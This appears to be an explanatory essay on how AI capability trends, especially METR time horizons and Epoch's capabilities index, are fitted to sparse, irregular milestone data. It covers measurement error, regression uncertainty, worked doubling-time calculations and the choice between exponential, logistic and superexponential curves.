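# Inferring AI capability trends from sparse and irregular milestone data

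## What data are AI capability trends fitted to?

An AI capability trend is an estimate of how fast the best AI systems are improving. Analysts produce one by fitting a line or curve to dated evidence of what AI could do. Forecasters extend these curves into the future. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have committed to using capability measurements when they decide which safety precautions a system needs.

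Analysts fit AI capability trends to *milestone data*, or dated records of progress, because no instrument measures AI capability at regular intervals. A new record appears whenever a company releases a model, a test becomes too easy, or somebody announces an achievement.

### Three kinds of milestone data

Researchers fit most trend lines to the scores of newly released models, including *frontier models*, which were the best or among the best at their release. Testers run each new model on a *benchmark*, a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and pair its score with its release date to get one data point. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with an index of general capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude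 Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

The date when a benchmark saturates is also evidence. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, released an enlarged set of software tasks in January 2026. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as "nearly saturated". On 8 May METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". No convention fixes the saturation date, so an analyst who needs a single one could defend February or May.

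Another kind of data is the headline achievement, the first time an AI system does some named thing. Huxiu's *人工智能八十年进化史* (2026), an eighty-year history of AI on a Chinese technology site, opens with familiar examples. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, GPT-3 showed in 2020 how much a language model could gain from size alone, and ChatGPT reached the public at the end of 2022. Judging by these events, progress seems to rise sharply in the last decade or so. The article then adds earlier steps that such lists omit, including the first formal model of a neuron in 1943 and the training method called backpropagation in 1986, which make the rise look much less sudden.

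A list like this gives dates but doesn't measure how much progress lies between milestones such as AlexNet and AlphaGo, so nobody can compute a growth rate from it without adding a scale from another source. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) doubt that even benchmark curves, which do have a scale, can settle whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget".

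### Time horizon

The best-known scale for frontier releases is METR's *time horizon*. METR collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each takes a human expert, mostly by timing paid experts. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies. AI models attempt these tasks too. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at about 110 minutes.

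A model's time horizon measures task difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have a success rate well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the code, who are closer to a fresh contractor than to someone who has worked on the project for years.

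### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks, so that models can be compared even when they are too far apart for any single test to suit both. The scale has no natural unit. Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A high score is weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

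### What makes the record awkward

AI capability trends are fitted to very few data points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, used 228 tasks to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models, 11 of which were state of the art when they were released. Testing a model takes around a thousand runs, but these produce only one number per model, so a trend line through the frontier models is fitted to 11 points. Trends fitted to subsets use even fewer. When METR first suggested, in 2025, that progress might have sped up the year before, it relied on six data points, according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

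The points also come at irregular intervals. METR's long-run trend includes three models from 2019 to the end of 2022 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) and many more after that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Some releases have no point. After its May 2026 update, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon, and METR asks readers not to treat its results as a complete record.

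A model's release date only approximates when its developer reached that level of capability. Kwa and colleagues date each model by the day its developer first announced it publicly, but the developer had the model before then, sometimes well before, and outsiders rarely know by how much. A constant delay shifts the whole trend line later without changing its slope, but a delay that varies over time can change the slope. For example, if two models reached their level of capability 24 months apart, and the developer held the earlier one back for six months and the later one for two, their release dates would be only 20 months apart, and progress would look a fifth faster than it was. The date can also belong to a different model from the one tested. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 by the time METR wanted to test it, so METR tested a later model that OpenAI advertised as equivalent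 and entered the result under GPT-3's date.

Every benchmark covers only part of the range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes this with an S-shaped curve. Models far too weak for a test all score at the level of guessing, and models that score close to 100% can still be far apart in ability. A higher score reliably indicates a better model only in the middle of the curve, and frontier models now pass through the middle quickly. METR had to write 66 very short tasks to measure models from before 2023 at all. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on just five of them, so the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a time horizon of about 12 hours for that model, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

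Finally, no fixed rule determines what goes into the record. METR says that it updated its pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria, and that the new pool probably follows a slightly different trend from the old one. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, which leaves a lot to judgement, and it scores a model only if it has results on at least four of them. Headline achievements are chosen by whoever writes the list, without even a stated preference.

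### Log scales and doubling times

Between GPT-2 and o3, the time horizon grew from 2 seconds to 6,600 seconds, a factor of 3,300. On an ordinary chart tall enough to show o3, GPT-2 and most of the models in between would sit almost on the horizontal axis. Analysts therefore plot time horizon on a *logarithmic scale*, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 2 minutes is as tall as the step from 1 hour to 2 hours.

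A straight line on such a chart means that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, which is exponential growth. In symbols, if the horizon *h* starts at *h*₀ and grows at a constant rate *r*, then after time *t*

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · e^(*rt*), and so ln *h*(*t*) = ln *h*₀ + *rt*.

The right-hand equation describes a straight line with slope *r*. The *doubling time* *T* is the time after which e^(*rT*) equals 2, which gives

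doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate ≈ 0.693 / *r*.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. That is a growth rate of 0.00335 per day, or about a 3.4-fold increase per year.

Doubling time is inversely proportional to growth rate, so a percentage fall in doubling time corresponds to a larger percentage rise in growth rate. METR's January revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and METR described this as progress 20% more rapid. That 20% is roughly the fall in doubling time, while the growth rate rose by 26%.

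On a log chart, a line that bends upwards means growth is faster than exponential, with shrinking doubling times, and a line that flattens means growth is slowing. The ECI needs no logarithm because Epoch designed it so that equal steps are meant to be equal improvements. As long as each 5-point rise in the ECI corresponds to one doubling of time horizon, a trend that is straight in the ECI is also straight in the logarithm of time horizon.

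Successive doublings can differ in difficulty even when the trend is a straight line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly all equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

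### Regression, residuals and forecasts

Real data points don't fall exactly on a line, so the slope has to be estimated. One crude way is to use only the first and last points. The time horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in the little over six years between GPT-2 and o3, so it doubled about every 6.3 months. *Linear regression* uses all the points, and finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to them. Kwa and colleagues ran it on the logarithm of time horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months).

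The vertical gap between a point and the line is its *residual*. The crude method gave a shorter doubling time largely because o3 has a positive residual, meaning it did better than the line predicts for its date. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a gap that large would occur by chance only about 6 times in 1,000 if the old trend still held, and took it as a hint that progress had sped up. But o3 is only one model, and a single unusually good release would look much the same even if the trend had not changed.

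A *confidence interval* shows how far an estimate might be off. If researchers could repeat a study many times, 95% intervals would contain the true value in about 95 cases out of 100. For the 207-day doubling time, the interval runs from 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 4.6 to 2.9 a year. Kwa and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly redrawing their tasks and test runs at random, so it reflects luck in the choice of tasks. It doesn't account for how the estimate would change with other models on the chart or another kind of curve.

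The fitted slope describes past progress, and a forecast assumes that it will persist. A working month of 167 hours is 6.5 doublings above o3's horizon of 110 minutes, so at 207 days per doubling the trend reaches it around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues give a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031, and warn that the trend could change and that their tasks may not represent real software work well. In practice, forecasters combine the trend with judgement. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra estimated that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own median guess to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run average.

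METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. How much of that difference is real depends on how precisely so few points can determine a rate, and on whether a straight line is the right shape for the trend. If the pace did change, the remaining questions are when it changed and how to distinguish the change from noise. All three figures also depend on which models and tasks METR selected.

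## How precisely can a handful of measurements fix a growth rate?

Error enters a fitted growth rate at two stages. METR first turns each model's task results into a time horizon, an estimate that may be wrong. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. A line through a dozen points would be uncertain even if every horizon were exact, because companies don't time their releases to follow a trend. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critic who thinks METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of ten still finds that this procedure "gets the main story right".

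### From task results to a time horizon

METR's January 2026 suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with 1 to 20 tasks in a family. An AI model typically tries each task eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then assumes that the model's success rate falls along an S-shaped *logistic* curve as tasks get longer. Barry, of METR, set out the formulas in a March 2026 note on how much the results depend on modelling choices. If a task takes a human time *t*, the probability *p* that the model succeeds at it is

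*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The number *h* is the 50% time horizon: when *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Solving for *t* gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any other probability:

*t* = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

At 80%, the bracket equals a quarter, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. With β = 0.6, the curve is flatter, and the same 50% horizon gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

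METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In symbols, it maximises

Σ *w* · [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)],

where the sum runs over all tasks, *S* is the model's observed success rate on a task, and *w* is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. The weight stops large families from dominating the result. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

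The confidence interval around each horizon comes from a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the study with different tasks. A computer draws families at random from the existing ones and puts each back after drawing it, so some families come up twice and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, and attempts within each task. It recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the new horizon, *h*\*. After *B* rounds, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of

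*h*\*₁, *h*\*₂, …, *h*\*_*B*.

The computer draws whole families of tasks first because tasks within a family resemble each other. If it drew tasks one by one, twenty variants of one task would count as twenty independent pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

Even so, the intervals are wide. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* concluded from that range that "there simply isn't enough data for reliable conclusions." The January suite, which has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as the old one, narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. That is still roughly a factor of two in each direction, which is common for METR's estimates.

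### What can move a single horizon

The bootstrap doesn't account for METR's choice of method, which matters more as models approach the limit of the suite, where few tasks remain to constrain the curve. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR thought would take a human more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Barry used this model for most of the checks in the March note because its horizon was the longest and therefore the most sensitive to modelling assumptions.

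Failures on very easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the fitted curve. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of passing a task and the model fails, the failure contributes log(0.001), or −6.9, to the log-likelihood. At a predicted 98% it contributes only −3.9. AI models do occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to avoid assigning those failures very low probabilities. For a strong model, this lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Barry demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

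METR's own code added to the problem. Until 3 March 2026, it multiplied the likelihood by 10 and subtracted β² before maximizing the result. This kind of penalty, called *regularization*, favours small β and so makes curves shallower. Barry calls it a mistake. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less.

The logistic curve is also only one reasonable choice. Barry tried about ten alternatives, including:

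- a logistic curve with the same β for every AI model;
- a logistic curve that never predicts more than 99.5% success, to allow for occasional slips;
- curves with thicker tails, which are less confident about easy tasks;
- a simple rolling average of success rates on tasks of similar length.

For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, Barry hid one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and scored its predictions for the hidden family. The logistic curve with a shared β predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate β for each model adds more noise than information. METR (2026) had already pointed out in a January note on the method's limitations that one β can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so better results on very hard tasks can lower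 a model's 80% horizon. METR thought a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, would be better, and Fithian and Nguyen later used one in their reanalysis.

A handful of tasks can change a horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve does. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, 34 are public, including all five that the suite takes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Leaving out the public tasks usually changes a 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

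A jump like that might mean the newer model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry found the high scores legitimate, since Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems in general, and took the episode to show how noisy a result from so few tasks can be. The difference between 12 hours and 7 is about three quarters of a doubling, or roughly three months of progress at the January estimate of 131 days per doubling.

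The human times are noisy as well. METR uses the geometric mean of experts' completion times, or a researcher's estimate if nobody has completed the task. Using tasks that several people completed, Barry calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that the factor is 4 for researchers' estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote a task for METR's main collection, HCAST, reports that the dataset gave 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one.

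This noise doesn't simply average out. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, since an overestimate helps put a task in that group. The strongest models' horizons depend on those tasks and are therefore probably too long. Barry estimated the size of the effect with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds extra noise to the task lengths, in steps, and refits the curve to 200 noisier datasets at each step. If λ is the amount of added noise, measured in multiples of the noise already there, SIMEX then fits

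horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(γλ).

Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise in the model, which multiplies the observed horizon by e^(−γ). Barry estimated that this lowers the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The method extrapolates from data with extra noise to data with none, where there are no observations. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

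Other corrections raise the horizons. METR averages the times of only the people who finished, which tends to leave out people who would have needed much longer. In the HCAST contributor's hypothetical example, a task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 100 hours would get about the same recorded time as one that takes them 1 to 10. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for failed human attempts and got horizons 28 to 47% longer. (ErnestScribbler is the pen name of Ofir Reich, whose code for the reanalysis is public.) Treating the human times as uncertain also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

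These corrections are similar in size and partly offset each other, so they give little reason to prefer a "corrected" horizon to METR's published one. Most also stay within METR's confidence intervals. Barry considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of analysis, and better statistical methods can't make up for missing tasks.

### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

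The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, even though a systematic error in human times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The formula for the slope explains why. Let *xᵢ* be a model's release date and *yᵢ* the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, so that one unit of *y* is one doubling. With *x̄* as the average date, the least-squares slope is

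*b* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)*yᵢ* / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)².

If each point has an error *eᵢ*, the slope changes by

Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)*eᵢ* / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)².

If every human time in the suite is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and on the log scale every *eᵢ* is the same number *c*. The top of the fraction becomes *c* · Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*), which is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. The whole line therefore moves up without changing slope. Correcting the error would delay the date at which the line reaches any given horizon by a fixed amount. For a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, the delay is about five months at 131 days per doubling.

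The slope changes when the error is related to release date, for example when it affects strong recent models more than weak old ones. One possible error of this kind, suggested by ErnestScribbler, is that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. Suppose a typical expert would need 16 hours for tasks that METR's stronger experts finished in 8, while the times for one-hour tasks are right. A measured rise from a 1-hour to an 8-hour horizon would then be four doublings for a typical expert instead of three, so a measured doubling time of 131 days over that range would become 98 days.

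The regularization mistake also made progress look faster than it was, because it tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones.

A different definition of the horizon can change the slope much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the point where the model's success curve crosses that of human experts, rather than where the model succeeds 50% of the time. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the success rate needed to match them falls as tasks get longer. This easier standard lengthens the horizons of strong models far more than those of weak ones, so the error no longer cancels out of the slope.

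METR's January revision shows that the choice of tasks can have the same effect. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15, changed 53, and switched to different software for running the tests, but kept the same method. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. With old models revised down and new ones revised up, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (interval 107 to 161). The two intervals overlap substantially, but METR warns against reading much into that, because each interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

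### The standard error of a slope

Suppose now that METR's horizons are all correct. The points would still scatter around the line, because some releases are better or worse than the trend for their date. With *n* models, the *standard error* of the slope, the typical size of its error, is

SE(*b*) = *s* / √Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)², where *s*² = (sum of squared residuals) / (*n* − 2).

The 95% interval is *b* ± *t* · SE(*b*). The multiplier *t* is close to 2 with many points, but it is 2.57 with seven points and 4.30 with four, because so few points also give a poor estimate of the scatter *s*.

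The denominator depends on how far the release dates spread out. If *n* models come at even intervals over a period of length *L*, the sum under the square root is roughly *nL*²/12. Doubling the length of the record with the same number of models therefore halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models within the same period cuts it by only about 30%. Dropping the first half of the record to estimate the recent pace halves both the number of models and the period, which makes the standard error about 2.8 times as large if the scatter stays the same.

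Points also differ in their influence on the slope. A point's *leverage* is

1/*n* + (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xⱼ* − *x̄*)².

A point's leverage measures how closely the fitted line follows that point. If the leverage is 0.8, raising the point by one doubling raises the line at that date by 0.8 of a doubling. Leverage depends only on the release dates and is highest for models released farthest from the average date. For a straight line, the leverages of all the points add up to 2.

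Leverage helps explain a reassuring result in METR's January revision, which left the doubling time from 2019 onwards unchanged at 196 days. METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old horizons in both fits. These three models were released much earlier than the others and so have a large effect on the slope, which kept it stable when the recent estimates changed.

### Seven models from METR's January tables

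The horizons in the table below come from METR's January 2026 release, and the dates are the models' public release dates. GPT-4 appears twice because METR tested its March and November 2023 versions. The last column shows the doubling time after removing that row's model and refitting the line to the other six.

| Model | Released | Day (*x*) | Horizon, minutes | log₂ of horizon (*y*) | Leverage | Doubling time without it |
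|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 14 Mar 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 0.56 | 104 days |
| GPT-4 1106 | 6 Nov 2023 | 237 | 3.6 | 1.85 | 0.29 | 137 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 | 5 | 2.32 | 0.17 | 137 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 | 0.17 | 130 days |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 | 0.19 | 133 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 | 0.26 | 135 days |
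| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 | 0.36 | 133 days |

The average date is day 571.9 and the average of *y* is 4.98. The slope and doubling time follow from two sums:

Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² = 781,891

Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)*yᵢ* = 5,980.8

*b* = 5,980.8 / 781,891 = 0.00765 doublings per day

doubling time = 1 / 0.00765 ≈ 131 days.

The squared residuals add up to 4.605, which gives the standard error and the interval:

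*s* = √(4.605 / 5) = 0.960

SE(*b*) = 0.960 / √781,891 = 0.00109

95% interval for *b* = 0.00765 ± 2.57 × 0.00109 = 0.00486 to 0.01044

95% interval for the doubling time = 96 to 206 days.

The interval is lopsided because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope. Horizons grew about 7-fold a year by the central estimate, and the data are compatible with anything from 3.4-fold to 14-fold.

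METR also estimated 131 days, although its set included models missing from these tables, such as OpenAI's o1-preview. Its interval of 107 to 161 days is much narrower because the bootstrap keeps the same models and so reflects little besides measurement error. A rough calculation gives a similar range. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, its standard deviation is about 0.51 doublings. Using 0.51 instead of 0.960 in the formula, with the usual multiplier of 1.96, gives 114 to 153 days. The actual scatter around the line is almost twice as large, so measurement error accounts for only about a quarter of its variance.

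Much of the remaining scatter comes from two models. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 did more than twice as well as the line predicts for its date, and GPT-4o reached only a third of its predicted 15 minutes. The residuals also come in runs, with the first model above the line, the next three below it and the last three above. The standard formula assumes that residuals are independent. Either nearby models share errors or a straight line is the wrong shape, and either way the range of 96 to 206 days probably understates the uncertainty.

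The first GPT-4 has by far the most influence on the slope. Without it, the doubling time falls from 131 days to 104. Removing Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changes the doubling time, since that model is much closer to the average date and to the line.

The seven models also show where METR's January speed-up came from. METR's earlier horizons for them, in the same order, were 5.4, 8.5, 9.2, 56, 94, 138 and 289 minutes. With these numbers, the same calculation gives a doubling time of 165 days, the figure METR reported before the revision. Since the models and dates are identical, the drop from 165 to 131 days comes entirely from the revised horizons. Nearly three quarters of it comes from the three oldest models, which include GPT-4 and GPT-4o and whose horizons METR lowered by 2 to 5 minutes.

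These January horizons still contain the regularization mistake, which METR corrected only in March. Reducing the horizons of all four 2025 models by the full 20% lengthens the doubling time from 131 days to 139, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

### The last two years

The 89-day doubling time that METR reported for models since 2024 looks like a large acceleration. The five models from GPT-4o onwards give almost the same answer:

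*b* = 1,973.3 / 178,315 = 0.01107 doublings per day, or a doubling time of about 90 days.

The 95% interval runs from 68 to 134 days, so it includes the 131 days estimated for the whole period since 2023. The estimate also leans heavily on its first point. GPT-4o came out more than nine months before the next model in the table, and among these five it has a leverage of 0.80. Without it, the other four give

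*b* = 369.9 / 44,490 = 0.00831 doublings per day, or a doubling time of about 120 days.

Four models released within nine months say very little about the pace on their own. Their 95% interval runs from 66 to 687 days.

The doubling time also changes if GPT-4o stays in the fit but its horizon is measured differently. In METR's earlier setup, with the old tasks and software, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes. Using that value instead of 5 minutes in the five-model fit lengthens the doubling time from 90 days to 106. METR's 89-day estimate depends somewhat less on one model because the full set also includes o1-preview, from September 2024, in the gap after GPT-4o. But any trend that starts in 2024 depends on a few early models with horizons of only a few minutes.

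Better estimates require more models, a longer record and tasks that the newest models still fail. METR's January suite had no task longer than 30 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update with a harder suite, which added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the longer tasks, the best models' horizons now reach about a human work week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), and horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months.

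Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month figure therefore can't represent AI research in general, much of which depends on judgement.

The November doubling time of 3.6 months is almost twice as fast as the seven months or so that the original 2025 paper found for the period from 2019, but only slightly faster than the January estimate for models since 2023. Newsroom America and Faisal both wrote that METR's original chart had shown a doubling every four months, which is close to the January estimate, not the original paper's. At about 110 days, the November figure lies inside both METR's interval of 107 to 161 days and the wider interval of 96 to 206 days from the seven models. It could therefore come from a pace that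 had not changed since 2023, and only a direct test for a break could distinguish that from a real acceleration.

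## Which curve should be drawn through the points?

A straight line on a log chart implies that the doubling time never changes. The residuals of the seven models in the previous section came in runs, which gives some reason to doubt this, because runs tend to appear when the true trend bends upwards. Other curves allow for a bend in either direction. Several of them fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

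### Six candidate curves

In the table below, *h* is the time horizon, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants to be estimated from the data. The last three columns project each curve from the same starting point, a 1-hour horizon initially growing at a rate of one doubling every six months. The remaining constants are illustrative: an exponent of 4 for the power law, a ceiling of 40 hours for the logistic curve, *c* = 0.25 per year for the double exponential, and a time to infinity of five years for the hyperbola.

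| Curve | Formula | Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *h* = *a* + *bt* | lengthens quickly | 2.4 hours | 3.8 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Power law | *h* = *a*(*t* + *c*)^*p* | lengthens slowly | 3.3 hours | 8.2 hours | 32 hours |
| Logistic | *h* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))) | steady at first, then growth stops | 3.8 hours | 12 hours | 35 hours |
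| Exponential | *h* = *a* · e^(*rt*) | constant | 4 hours | 16 hours | 256 hours |
| Double exponential | ln *h* = *a* + *b* · e^(*ct*) | keeps shrinking | 4.8 hours | 37 hours | 13,700 hours |
| Hyperbolic | ln *h* = *a* + *b* / (*d* − *t*) | shrinks to zero at date *d* | 5.7 hours | 102 hours | 1.1 trillion hours |

A logistic curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential. It is steepest at its *inflection point*, halfway to the ceiling *L*, and then levels off. The double exponential and the hyperbola are *superexponential*, meaning their doubling times keep shrinking. The hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date *d*, its singularity, which the double exponential never does.

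After one year, all the curves except the linear one are between 3.3 and 5.7 hours. METR's estimate for a single model is typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so one new measurement could hardly distinguish these curves. Three years later, the logistic curve is close to its ceiling and the hyperbola has passed the length of any possible human task.

### Why early data can't fix a ceiling or a singularity

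Let *E* be the exponential that a logistic curve follows at first, *E* = *L* · e^(*k*(*t* − *m*)). The logistic formula then becomes

*h* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*L*).

As long as *E* is far below the ceiling, the denominator is almost 1 and *h* is almost equal to *E*. Early data therefore determine only the two constants in *E*, the growth rate *k* and the product *L* · e^(−*km*). A ceiling of 100 hours gives practically the same early curve as a ceiling of 10,000 hours with a later inflection point.

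The logistic curve falls below the exponential by the fraction *h*/*L*. The gap is 10%, or 0.15 of a doubling, at a tenth of the ceiling, and a full doubling at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. The seven models scatter around their line by 0.96 doublings, so the gap becomes as large as the scatter only when the trend is halfway to its ceiling. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting a logistic curve, saying that with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

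A forecast attached to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, ran into this problem. The forecasters used a logistic curve to extend AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0, above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human expert. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, fitted the ceiling to the same scores instead, and in that fit AI had already nearly reached it. The forecasters reported that moving the ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference, but they didn't report the effect of a ceiling below 1.5, such as 1.4, with which AI would never match the best human.

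The date of a singularity is no easier to estimate. Fitting the hyperbolic formula to the January horizons of the seven models gives 2029 as the best estimate of when the curve reaches infinity. By the usual 95% criterion, the seven points are also compatible with every date from August 2026 onwards, and with no singularity. Removing one model, the first GPT-4 from March 2023, moves the best estimate to the 2040s, so the curve is no basis for a forecast.

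### METR's reasons for the exponential

Kwa and colleagues (2025) tried a linear curve and a hyperbola and found that both fitted poorly. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon (*R*² ≥ 0.96) with only two constants. Because they had only 12 frontier models, Kwa and colleagues expected any curve with more constants to fit the noise and predict worse.

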